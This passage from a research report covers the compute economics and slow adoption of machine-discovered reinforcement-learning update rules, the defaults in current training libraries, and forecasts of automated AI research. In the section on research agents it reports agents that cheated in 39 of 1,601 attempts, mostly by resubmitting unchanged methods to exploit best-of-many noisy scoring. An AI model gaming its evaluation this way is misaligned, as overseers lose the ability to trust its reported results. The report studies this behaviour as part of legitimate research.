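later runs. To measure s, a researcher can pick a target return and compare how much training each method needs to reach it. If PPO needs 30 million steps and the new rule needs 24 million at the same cost per step, s is 0.2.

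If LPO saved 20% of the training in each later run, it would break even after 21,504/0.2 = 107,520 runs. A 5% saving would raise that to 430,080. Nobody knows the true figure, because Lu and colleagues published learning curves without measuring the training saved. They also designed the search to maximise the final return, not to reach PPO's return sooner.

LPO's search took only 192 GPU-hours despite its 21,504 runs, because each run averaged about 32 seconds of GPU time. With a 20% saving, the search breaks even after 192/0.2 = 960 GPU-hours of later training, or five days on a machine with eight such GPUs. A laboratory whose runs each take a full day on one GPU would break even after 40 runs if the 20% saving also held for these much longer runs. That is a big assumption, because every inner run in the search was short.

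The formula also assumes that the search succeeds. If only one search in three produces a useful rule, finding one takes three searches on average, which triples LPO's break-even point to 322,560 runs. There is little published evidence about this success rate, because researchers usually run each search once.

For a learned optimizer, s must also include the extra time per step. OPEN made each step take 64% longer on Breakout, so it would need 39% fewer steps to match Adam's training time.

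### VeLO's missing savings

The amount of later training needed to recover the compute spent on VeLO's search depends heavily on the saving, s. With the claimed fourfold to sixteenfold speed-ups on half of the test tasks and no gain on the other half, s would average about 40%, and the search compute would be recovered after 10,000 TPU-months of later training. A large company or the whole research field could plausibly do that much.

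*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* tested these claims on four standard tasks outside reinforcement learning, including image classification and medical scan reconstruction. The study compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at their default settings, measuring how long each took to reach a target loss within a time limit set for each task. VeLO was given one of two training lengths in advance, and with either one it reached the training-loss target on only one of the four tasks. It reached three of the four validation targets, which use data kept out of training.

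The study found that VeLO gave no consistent gain in speed or final loss. On image classification, its final training loss was 0.105, compared with 0.047 for Adam, though it had the lowest training loss of any optimizer tested on a task with graph data. If a learned optimizer saves no compute on average, no amount of later use will make up for the compute used to meta-train it. The outlook is worse for reinforcement learning, because agents trained with VeLO stopped improving early.

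According to the study, a search has already found good solutions to its own training tasks, so only savings on new tasks can offset its cost. Disco57's record on Atari, where it was trained, therefore does little to justify that cost, but its results on ProcGen and NetHack, which were new to it, could.

### Spreading the cost over many users

Few laboratories will train 107,520 agents on small simulated robots, but a published rule's users need only reach that total together, for example if a thousand of them train 108 agents each. Some studies exceed that total on their own. At a saving of 20%, Adkins and colleagues' 4.3 million Brax runs would have saved 40 times the compute used in LPO's search.

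The best economic argument for a compute-heavy search is that the rule it finds can be copied with almost no effort. The two-line Discovered Policy Optimisation is particularly easy to share. Anyone can also use Disco103's released weights, provided they have an agent with the right outputs and the program that runs the rule. If the rule cut training compute by 20%, its users would together have to apply it to training that ordinarily takes 614,400 core-hours before the savings matched the compute used in the search. Disco57's weights are not public, so only training inside DeepMind can make up for the compute used in its search.

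But each user has to check that the rule works. If a thousand users each spend 20 runs on this, they add 20,000 runs to the total and almost double LPO's break-even point, to about 207,500. A rule with a reputation for failing on some tasks needs more checking, which can cancel out a small saving.

Someone choosing a method today can ignore the cost of the original search, because that money is already spent. Discovered Policy Optimisation is worth using if it saves more than it costs to install and test. The break-even calculation matters to whoever decides whether to pay for the next search.

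### What the same runs could buy for PPO

That decision also depends on what else the money could buy. LPO's 21,504 runs would be enough to tune PPO on 336 tasks at 64 runs each, the larger of Eimer and colleagues' tuning budgets.

The LPO budget could also be used to find a better set of defaults, which would compete directly with LPO. It would cover Adkins and colleagues' whole grid of 625 combinations on five robots, with almost seven runs for each combination on each robot. Alternatively, it could test every pairing of 20 clipping ranges and 20 entropy bonuses, with 53 runs per pair.

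Nobody appears to have tuned PPO at LPO's budget. In Eimer and colleagues' tests, 16 runs per robot were enough for an improvement, so tuning would probably bring most of its gains early and the last 10,000 runs might add little. No clipping range gives PPO the rollback that LPO learned, so tuning couldn't reproduce LPO's advantage if rollback accounts for it. If the advantage comes mainly from more exploration, a better entropy bonus might match it with a few dozen runs. It therefore makes sense to tune PPO first and run a search only if a gap remains.

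### Three lifetimes per game

Oh and colleagues say that the search for Disco57 needed only about three training lifetimes per game, and that this was arguably more efficient than designing a rule by hand. Across 57 games, that is about 171 lifetimes, compared with LPO's 21,504 inner runs, even though DiscoRL's search had far more to discover. Meta-gradients make this possible by letting the search adjust the rule many times while each agent is still learning.

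The claim is plausible if it refers only to experience. Testing 20 hand-written variants twice on each of the 57 games would take 2,280 runs. The researchers' final Atari test of Disco57 took 114 runs, two-thirds as many as the search.

Counting only experience understates the computing used in the search. A lifetime in the search takes more computing than an ordinary one because the program also differentiates through the agent's updates. If it takes k times as much, and Disco57 saves 20% on each ordinary run, it breaks even after 171 × k / 0.2 = 855 × k runs. That is 855 runs if k is 1 and 8,550 if k is 10, which is 150 passes through the 57 games. A large laboratory could do either number of runs, but it would need to know k and the saving per run, s, to tell whether the search reduced its total computing.

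The claim also covers only the search that produced the final rule. The team ran at least five more searches for its ablations. If each had used as much compute as the main search, the total would be about 390,000 core-hours. Finding Disco57 didn't require all of that, because the extra searches were partly experiments for the article, and some may have been smaller. But a team starting from nothing would have to run similar trials, and probably some that failed completely.

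Huang and colleagues' work on learned optimizers shows how much development can add to the advertised meta-training time. One version of their method takes 4 hours and 23 minutes to meta-train. To configure it, they tried nine values for how closely the network should imitate the direction of a hand-designed optimizer's step, and nine for how often training should restart from a late stage. If all 18 trials ran to full length, they took about 79 hours. The researchers then spent more time training language models to compare the finalists.

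The human side of the comparison is just as incomplete, because nobody appears to have counted the experiments behind PPO. A fair count would include the ideas that its designers dropped and split the credit for methods that DiscoRL took from people, such as Retrace and Adam. DiscoRL's total should also include the five years of research on how to set up the search. Oh and colleagues have good evidence that a search can be quick once people know how to run it, but not that the whole project took fewer resources than human design. A second search with the same recipe, on new environments, would avoid most of the development work and be a much better test.

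### Cheaper meta-gradients

Kemaev and colleagues developed MixFlow-MG to reduce the memory and time that meta-gradients need. Adjusting the rule requires computing how each agent's gradient would change if the agent's parameters were slightly different. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per parameter, describes this change. For an agent with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries, so the program computes only the product of the Hessian and a vector, without constructing the full matrix.

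Standard programs compute vH by working backwards through a calculation that itself runs backwards, which requires keeping many intermediate results in memory. The Hessian H is symmetric, so vH and Hv contain the same numbers. For example, if the rows of H are (2, 1) and (1, 3) and v is (1, 2), both products are (4, 7). MixFlow-MG can therefore compute Hv instead, working forwards through the inner calculation, and can discard many intermediate results as soon as it has used them.

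The method passes the agent's gradient to the update function as a separate input, which takes only a few changed lines of code and keeps the meta-gradient exact. In a representative test, it cut the memory for intermediate results by up to 95%, but the memory for the agent's parameters and saved states does not shrink in this way.

The reported cut of up to 25% in running time lowers the break-even point by a quarter at most. The saved memory may matter more, because it allows larger agents or chains of more than the 20 updates that DiscoRL used. A longer chain could help a search find rules whose benefits appear late in training. But computing time still grows in proportion to its length, so each adjustment of the rule would take about ten times as long with 200 updates as with 20.

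## What practitioners use in 2025 and 2026

Default settings in public training libraries are the best available evidence of what practitioners use, because many people never change them. By mid-2026, human-designed methods had partly replaced PPO in language-model training. AdamW was still the usual optimizer, and PPO was still a standard choice for simulated robots.

### How GRPO changes PPO

For a language model, PPO's value network is often as large as the model itself, and it needs its own optimizer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes this network. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for part of the company's TRL library, explains the replacement. The model answers the same question several times (eight by default), and a reward function scores each answer. The advantage of answer i is

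$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where R is the list of rewards for that question. Every token (word fragment) in the answer gets the same advantage. Suppose that one of four answers is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, which gives the correct answer an advantage of 1.5 and each of the others −0.5. The group's average reward thus takes the place of V.

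Working without a value network saves memory but gives GRPO less precise feedback. PPO's value network can help locate the step where an answer went wrong, while GRPO discourages every token in a wrong answer, including the good steps. If all the answers to a question get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. GRPO also needs several attempts from the same starting point. That is easy for a language model, but someone would have to put a physical robot back in the same position each time.

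GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective, with the usual ε of 0.2. Under TRL's default settings, however, clipping has no effect, because TRL makes only one update per batch of answers before generating new ones. The new and old policies are still identical at that update, so every probability ratio r is exactly 1.

Discovered Policy Optimisation would make no difference there either. Any drift function that meets the conditions from *Mirror Learning* is zero and flat at r = 1, so replacing the clip with its 2022 formula would produce the same update. The choice of drift matters only when the ratios move away from 1. This happens when training reuses answers for several updates, or when the answers come from slightly older weights, as they can in Prime Intellect's training library, prime-rl.

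### GRPO's successors

Researchers have since revised GRPO many times, usually by changing one visible part of the formula:

- DAPO gives every token equal weight. The original GRPO gives every answer equal weight, so a token in a 100-token answer counts nine times as much as one in a 900-token answer. DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit to 1.28 and, as Swift's *DAPO* guide explains, skips questions on which all the answers get the same reward.
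- GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its tokens' ratios. If an answer has two tokens with ratios of 2 and 0.5, its ratio is 1 and GSPO clips neither.
- CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced with its M1 model, turns the clipped ratio into a fixed weight. At A = 1 and r = 1.5, with a limit of 1.2, PPO stops reinforcing the token, but CISPO continues with a weight of 1.2.
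- DPPO limits how far the policy moves without relying on the ratio. One version looks at the change in a token's probability. A rise from 0.001 to 0.002 gives r = 2, which PPO would clip, but the probability has changed by only 0.001, so DPPO can keep reinforcing the token. Despite its initials, DPPO has nothing to do with Discovered Policy Optimisation.

### A hand-designed formula that resembles the discovered one

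Another successor, SAPO, partly reproduces a machine-made discovery. Hugging Face credits it to the team behind the Qwen language models. SAPO replaces clipping with a smooth curve, so that each token contributes f(r)A to the objective, where

$$f(r) = \frac{4}{\tau}\,\sigma\big(\tau(r-1)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The recommended τ is 1 for positive advantages and 1.05 for the rest. Differentiating with respect to r gives the slope

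$$A\big[1-\tanh^2(\tau(r-1)/2)\big].$$

For A = 1 and r above 1, this is exactly the slope of Discovered Policy Optimisation. The table compares the two at several points, with ε = 0.2 for PPO:

| Advantage A | Ratio r | PPO's slope | Discovered Policy Optimisation | SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.54 | 2.36 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.34 | −0.93 |
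| −1 | 0.1 | 0 | +8.98 | −0.81 |

Unlike the discovered formula, SAPO has no rollback, and its curve fades at the same rate for positive advantages of any size.

It is unclear whether the Qwen team knew of the 2022 formula. If it did not, the overlap is some evidence that the search behind Learnt Policy Optimisation found something useful. It would also show that people can reach the same idea without such a search, since replacing a hard limit with a smooth one is a natural thing to try.

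### Defaults in language-model libraries

Five libraries show how far these methods have spread. Besides TRL and prime-rl, they are verl, which began at ByteDance, AReaL and Tunix. The second column is blank where only a list of supported methods is available:

| Library | Default | Other methods offered |
|---|---|---|
| TRL's GRPO trainer | GRPO with DAPO's equal weighting of tokens | The original GRPO, Dr. GRPO, CISPO, SAPO and three more losses |
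| verl | Advantages from a value network, as in PPO | GRPO, GSPO, CISPO, SAPO, DPPO and others |
| prime-rl | GRPO's advantages with a loss similar to DPPO's | CISPO, IcePop or the user's own loss |
| AReaL | | PPO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO, LitePPO, RLOO, GSPO, DAPO, SAPO |
| Tunix | | PPO, GRPO, GSPO, DAPO, Dr. GRPO |

In these libraries, the methods that have taken PPO's place are all human designs. TRL's GRPO trainer drops the value network. Prime-rl also drops it, and replaces PPO's clipping with what Prime Intellect calls its "handpicked" loss. PPO has not disappeared, though. Users of verl who want GRPO still have to select it, according to the library's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* guide, and GRPO's designers describe it as a variant of PPO.

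No machine-discovered rule appears among the eight losses in TRL's documentation of 26 June 2026, the ten policy losses in verl's code of 9 July 2026 (from PPO's clip to CISPO), or the methods listed on Tunix's *Algorithms* page. All three lists omit Discovered Policy Optimisation, Disco103 and the GRPO variants produced by POISE, a language-model search.

Practitioners have moved away from Adam less than from PPO. TRL's GRPO trainer uses AdamW by default with weight decay set to zero, which makes it the same as plain Adam. The other defaults are those Kingma and Ba recommended in 2014, except for a much smaller step size of 0.000001. TRL lets users supply another optimizer, so they could try a learned one such as OPEN.

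### What public code cannot show

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their strongest models with private code, which may use different algorithms from those in the public libraries. A company that found a better update rule would have a commercial reason to keep it secret, and DeepMind has not released the weights of Disco57.

Evidence about open models is better because some developers publish their training methods. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with GRPO, and MiniMax described CISPO in the paper on its own model. But each paper covers only one model, and the developers may have changed methods since. The absence of discovered rules from public libraries is therefore good evidence about open practice but weak evidence about what the largest laboratories use.

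### Muon, Lion and AdamW

Adam's most visible challenger is Muon, an optimizer designed by people for the large weight matrices inside a neural network. Like Adam, it keeps a running average of the gradient. It then treats this average as a matrix X and evens out its strength in different directions. Muon first scales X so that its squared entries add up to 1, and then repeatedly applies

$$X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,(XX^{\top})X + 2.0315\,(XX^{\top})^2X.$$

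Suppose the average gradient is a 2 × 2 matrix with 3 and 0.3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. After five rounds, the default in PyTorch, the diagonal entries are about 0.70 and 0.71. The weaker direction started at a tenth of the stronger one's size and now gets about as large a step.

PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, now includes Muon, but Muon updates only two-dimensional matrices. In PyTorch's example, AdamW updates the biases, embeddings and other parameters. Muon, like the learned optimizer Celo2, therefore replaces Adam only in part.

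Switching from AdamW to Muon can be easy because, according to PyTorch, Muon can reuse the learning rate and weight decay already tuned for AdamW if it applies an adjustment from Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models. The adjustment multiplies Muon's learning rate by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's larger dimension. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a typical entry of Muon's evened-out update is about 1/64, and the multiplier of 0.2 × 64 = 12.8 brings it to about 0.2, similar in size to AdamW's updates.

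Large training systems can make switching to Muon harder. NVIDIA's *Muon Optimizer* guide instructs users to turn off three features that do not work with Muon, including the distributed optimizer. The guide's example is for supervised fine-tuning, so it is not evidence that people use Muon for reinforcement learning.

Lion is the only machine-discovered method with some use in this area. A training library from Harvard's Kempner Institute offers both Lion and Muon but recommends AdamW as the "known-good" default. It suggests Lion to users who want to halve the optimizer's memory and are willing to retune the learning rate. *AdamW → Lion → Muon*, a tutorial on a personal website, also calls AdamW the safe default. It rates Lion as roughly equal to AdamW in quality and Muon as better for language modelling.

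Lion shows that users will accept a discovered optimizer if it is a short formula with a clear practical benefit. The benefit here is lower memory use, and these recommendations concern pretraining, when a language model learns from large amounts of text, so they don't conflict with Lion's poor results under PPO. In Mukherjee and colleagues' tests of reinforcement learning for language models, even plain gradient descent did about as well as AdamW, so there is less pressure to replace Adam in that setting.

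### Simulated robots and games

On simulated robots, PPO's main rivals are other hand-designed methods, such as SAC and CrossQ. CrossQ is a variant of SAC that leaves out the slowly updated copies of the value networks. SLM Lab's *Continuous Benchmark* reports tests of all three methods on 11 MuJoCo tasks from January to March 2026, with four runs per task. PPO and SAC each had the highest average score on four tasks, and CrossQ had the highest on three.

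PPO scored higher than SAC on Humanoid (2,661 against 1,990), but it trained for ten times as many steps. On Ant, PPO trained for five times as many steps and still scored lower (2,138 against 4,943). PPO is therefore not the obvious choice when experience is scarce, but it runs faster per step than SAC, which makes it attractive when simulation is fast.

PPO also remains in use because people build other methods on top of it. In *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyngset, Raanaas and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm with the PPO program from Stable-Baselines3, a popular library. They changed some settings, such as the clipping range, and left the rest at the library's defaults. They wanted to store many skills in little memory by training small add-on matrices instead of whole networks, which took "very little modification"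 of the PPO program. A different update rule would add risk to a project like this without helping to answer the research question.

*OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), from a project led from the company Dobot Robotics, aims to improve on PPO by going back to promising points in an agent's experience and trying new continuations from them. The method had a higher return than PPO on 34 of 57 Atari games, a lower one on 22 and the same on one. But it still trains the policy with PPO's clipped objective, multiplied by a weight that corrects for the repeated starting points.

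GRPO has also begun to spread beyond language models. DexForce's *RL Algorithms* page for the robotics library EmbodiChain describes PPO as the mainstream method of its type and lists GRPO as another option. This is only one robotics library, but it fits the pattern in the language-model libraries.

### DiscoRL's repository and a volunteer's port

DiscoRL has attracted some interest outside DeepMind. By 5 December 2025, Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL* (2025) repository on the code-sharing site GitHub had 370 stars and 26 forks, which are copies that people can modify. A star may be only a bookmark, so these numbers measure curiosity better than use.

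The repository is a research release. It contains a minimal program for running and meta-training the rule, and its only environments are two versions of the small game Catch. DeepMind states that it will not actively maintain the code, so a company that built a product on Disco103 would have to fix bugs and keep up with changes in other software itself.

The code is written in JAX, Google's numerical computing library, while most language-model training uses PyTorch. A volunteer who wanted to try Disco103 on language models therefore translated it into PyTorch. The volunteer announced the port on Hugging Face's forum, in *I ported Google DeepMind's state of the art reinforcement learning rule*, but reported no results. Even in PyTorch, Disco103 makes separate predictions for every action, which is impractical with a vocabulary as large as a language model's. Neither the repository's description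 nor the forum post mentions use in a product.

### Why uptake has been slow

Satisfaction with PPO probably doesn't explain why practitioners haven't switched to machine-discovered algorithms. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PPO as widely used but difficult to tune. The many revisions of GRPO also show that practitioners are willing to change their update rule.

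Disco103's opacity is an obvious handicap. Dr. GRPO began when researchers noticed from GRPO's formula that dividing by an answer's length biased training, and removed the division. Nobody can correct Disco103 this way, because its behaviour is spread over the weights of a recurrent network. If a training run fails, an engineer can inspect PPO's ratios and advantages, but has much less idea of what to look for in a learned rule. But opacity cannot explain why Discovered Policy Optimisation is neglected, since that rule is only two lines long.

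An even bigger obstacle for Disco103 is that it doesn't support continuous actions or large vocabularies. In language-model training, GRPO became popular partly because it removed a network, whereas Disco103 would add several new predictions and a second network to process them. None of these obstacles applies to Discovered Policy Optimisation.

Switching to a discovered algorithm takes little work when the algorithm is a short formula, so the effort explains little of why such algorithms aren't more widely used. In verl, a programmer can register a new policy loss under a name and select it in the settings. The library already passes that function the old and new log-probabilities and the advantages, which is all that Discovered Policy Optimisation requires. Prime Intellect's *bring your own algorithms* guide describes a similar option for prime-rl. According to AReaL's *PPO, GRPO, and Related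 Algorithms* guide, a user can switch from GRPO to GSPO or SAPO by changing one or two command-line settings. Disco103 would take much more work, because users would have to change the agent's outputs as well as its loss.

Lack of time is also a weak explanation for the older rules' absence from libraries. DPPO appeared in February 2026 and was in verl's code by July, whereas Discovered Policy Optimisation has been public since 2022 and OPEN since 2024. DPPO had the advantage of being designed for language models, but four years would have been enough for someone to adapt Discovered Policy Optimisation's two-line formula. Lack of time is a more plausible explanation for Disco103's absence, since it has been available only since 2025.

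Practitioners probably haven't adopted Discovered Policy Optimisation because nobody has shown a gain where they would need one. Its published wins are on small simulated robots and miniature games, mostly against PPO with default settings. Under TRL's defaults, it could not change training at all. A useful test would compare it with both PPO's clip and SAPO in verl, using several updates per batch. Since SAPO already has the same slope for part of its range, the test would mainly show whether rollback and damping large advantages help a language model.

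## What the record implies for forecasts of automated discovery

These cases could support two opposite forecasts. Researchers have published discovered update rules since 2020 and hardly any default has changed, so a forecaster could allow for a long gap between discovery and use. But DiscoRL's rules improved with more environments and compute, and Oh and colleagues suggest that automated methods may come to lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms. Both forecasts tend to conflate how likely a search is to find a better rule, how likely people are to adopt it, and how much its use would speed up AI progress.

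*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites two forecasts that show why the difference matters. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked a panel how likely it was that effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. These forecasts are compatible, because a system could be able to build its successor while its owners hold it back or a chip shortage keeps overall progress at the old pace.

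### Does slow uptake mean slow automation?

Discovered Policy Optimisation is the best evidence for a long delay before adoption, since it is still missing from the main libraries after four years. Some hand-designed rules, such as DPPO, spread much faster, but DPPO and GRPO's other successors are the ones that caught on out of a much larger number of proposals. Most hand-designed variants of PPO probably go unused too. Nobody appears to have counted how many become an option in a major library, so there is no firm rate to compare with that of discovered algorithms.

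The lack of uptake so far is only weak evidence that machine-discovered rules are no better than hand-designed ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 hand-designed rules becomes a default somewhere. If discovered rules do equally well, the chance that none of about ten has become a default is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. If they are five times as likely to succeed, the chance is still 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. A forecaster who started at 50% on each case should therefore move only to about 60% on the less favourable one.

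No discovered rule has yet clearly beaten a tuned PPO on the tasks most practitioners care about, so the argument is also wrong to assume that they left a proven improvement unused. The record is therefore better evidence that good rules are hard to find than that they take years to spread.

### When the searcher is also the user

Adoption has been faster inside Google. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini language models rewrite a program, automatic evaluators run and score each version, and an evolutionary procedure picks the programs that go into later prompts. By May 2025, Google had been using one of the system's discoveries, a rule for scheduling work in data centres, for over a year. The company says the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity. The design of an upcoming Google TPU also includes a circuit that AlphaEvolve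 simplified.

A year later, AlphaEvolve was a regular tool for TPU design, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The system had also taken two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory), work that had previously taken people months. Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google, reported in July 2026 that the system was generally available. These are all the company's own claims, and the company does not say how many of AlphaEvolve's proposals it tried and dropped.

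Several conditions made adoption easier than it would be for a PPO replacement. Google owned both the search and the systems it improved, so it did not have to convince outsiders. The scores measured something close to what the company wanted, such as shorter running time, whereas a high return on the Ant benchmark is a poor guide to performance on someone else's robot. Engineers could also verify that the new circuit gave correct results, but no such check exists for an update rule. The scheduling rule is readable code, which Google DeepMind says made it easier to debug, predict and deploy.

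Neither announcement lists an update rule or a general replacement for Adam among the deployed results. AlphaEvolve changed an optimizer in one project, but only inside a program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. Its record therefore shows that a company can put a discovery to use quickly when it owns the system and can measure the benefit, but not that machines can find a better PPO. A laboratory that automated its own research would often meet both conditions, so adoption in public libraries is a poor guide to how soon it would use its own discoveries.

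### How far DiscoRL's trend reaches

The scaling argument rests on two main rules, Disco57 and Disco103, and an experiment on ProcGen. Many different curves fit so few results. Suppose, with invented scores, that a rule found by searching on 57 environments scores 50 on a held-out test, and one found by searching on 103 scores 60. If every doubling of the environments adds the same number of points, the score will reach about 98 with 1,000 environments. But the two scores fit equally well on a curve that approaches a ceiling of 65, with the remaining gap shrinking by two-thirds for every 46 environments added. On that curve, the score with 1,000 environments will be about 65.

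Extending the trend requires many more demanding environments. The search for Disco103 already used three of the best-known benchmarks, and a benchmark used in a search can no longer serve as a held-out test. Gaspard tried to remove this limit with randomly generated games, but the rule he found with them lost to DQN on every human-designed task.

Between Learned Policy Gradient and DiscoRL, people redesigned the agent's predictions and the search itself, in addition to increasing the scale. The trend shows what happens when a fixed discovery method gets more environments and computing power. To lead the design of algorithms, machines would also have to improve the discovery method.

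*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes that a system achieves recursive gain if it helps build a new system that is better at making improvements, so that the next step takes less work or goes further for the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from one system to the next. DiscoRL has not shown even one recursive gain. Its search starts from a random rule and relies on Adam and an ordinary policy gradient, so nothing suggests that having Disco57 made Disco103 easier to find. AlphaEvolve comes closer because it has slightly shortened the training of the Gemini models it runs on.

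### Are searches a good guide to research agents?

Past results from meta-gradients and evolution strategies may give the wrong base rate for forecasting what research agents built on language models will discover. Both methods adjust numbers within a form that people have fixed in advance. The search behind Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), for example, could change the drift function but could never have shown that the advantage estimates were the real problem. A research agent built on a language model can read papers, rewrite any part of a program and run a small experiment before a large one.

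AlphaEvolve lies between the two. Language models edit the code directly, but evaluators provide the feedback, according to the white paper by Kozlovskii, Ruiz and colleagues. Somebody has to specify the goal, which can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. The effort seems to vary a lot, since Google DeepMind says it set up most of its own mathematical experiments within hours.

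Research agents have done well on tasks with clear scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five agents retrain a small language model to correct one fault, such as deception or agreeing with a user's false belief. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each method they tried could train for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a team could work for up to 48 hours. The score was a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed none of the gap to a perfect result on one benchmark scored zero overall, even if it improved the others.

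For each of the ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents found a higher-scoring method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each team of agents was judged by the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Thirty new runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

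The agents behaved in some of the same ways as the language models that wrote update rules. They mostly followed the dominant literature, and 98% of their methods for reducing agreement with false beliefs used the same basic technique. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, deliberately exploiting the bias from reporting the best of many noisy results.

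In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 helped improve a stronger model, but the test did not show whether that model could then make the next improvement with less work.

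Agents did much worse when there was no fixed score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8 for each question. The unpublished papers' authors reviewed the results as if for a major conference and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

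The agents completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but their judgement was poor. They abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unreliable tests, and left more than half of the budget for model access unspent. When automated reviewers objected to the research design, the agents usually added caveats instead of changing it. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led to nearly all the same failures. However, two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the submissions.

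The search for a better PPO has features of both studies. An agent can measure the return on Ant or Breakout, but no single score shows whether a rule would make a good default on untried tasks. Current agents could probably write and run a search like LPO's. It is less clear whether they would have recognised rollback in the plots, decided that the spikes did not matter and reduced the rest to two lines. Giving up after a small test is also especially risky in reinforcement learning, because results vary widely between runs and some rules overtake PPO only late in training.

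*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a further risk in tasks that are hard to supervise, namely systematic errors that neither agents nor people notice. Weak baselines could easily cause such errors in algorithm research. RLDiscover's median gain shrank sharply when Li and colleagues repeated the search from better code. A research agent that never started from the better code would have reported the larger gain.

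### From a better rule to faster progress

A large improvement to one step can have little effect on the whole process. AlphaEvolve made one kernel (a small program that carries out a single operation on a chip) 23% faster, and Google DeepMind says this cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A step that runs 23% faster takes 1 − 1/1.23 = 19% less time, so the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of training time, and even eliminating it would have saved only that 5%.

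Cunningham and colleagues model this with two necessary processes whose compute costs add up:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes and A is the overall efficiency, so each fraction is a cost. Suppose that training a model costs 100 units of compute, of which reinforcement learning takes 20, and that discovered rules improve only the reinforcement learning:

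| Efficiency of reinforcement learning | Its cost | Everything else | Total | Its share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| 2 times | 10 | 80 | 90 | 11% |
| 10 times | 2 | 80 | 82 | 2% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0% |

When reinforcement learning accounts for 20% of the total, doubling its efficiency saves 10%. After a tenfold improvement, even a perfect learning rule could save only another 2% of the original total. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary burst of progress a growth spurt, which stalls unless AI also improves the process that accounts for the rest.

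The 10% saving is small compared with the usual pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, based on an estimate for language model pretraining. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result falls by 10% in about five weeks. A rule that halved the compute needed for reinforcement learning would therefore bring AI progress forward once, by about five weeks. The rule would be worth more if it also let agents learn things that no amount of PPO training could teach them, but this calculation doesn't include that benefit.

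A forecast must also allow for the chance that the search never finds the rule or that nobody uses it. If the search has a 50% chance of finding the rule, a laboratory has a 20% chance of then adopting it within a year, and adoption would save 10% of training compute, the expected saving is 0.5 × 0.2 × 10% = 1% of training compute.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in researchers or computing. In their model, this requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

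- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort, which they put at about 1;
- how much research effort rises as AI systems become more capable, which is largely unknown;
- how strongly capability responds to more efficient algorithms, which they put at about 6.5.

The unknown number must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so one more point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

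Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point gained on the index has recently raised productivity by about 9%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive after the company's models had gained 16 points, and 9% per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, which would put the true value below 9% per point. They also think the value is rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. PPO's survival is weak evidence for or against such an acceleration, because the reported productivity gains come from AI systems that help with engineering, not from discovered update rules.

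### What would move a forecast

Each of the three quantities calls for different evidence:

| Quantity | Evidence for a higher forecast | Evidence for a lower forecast |
|---|---|---|
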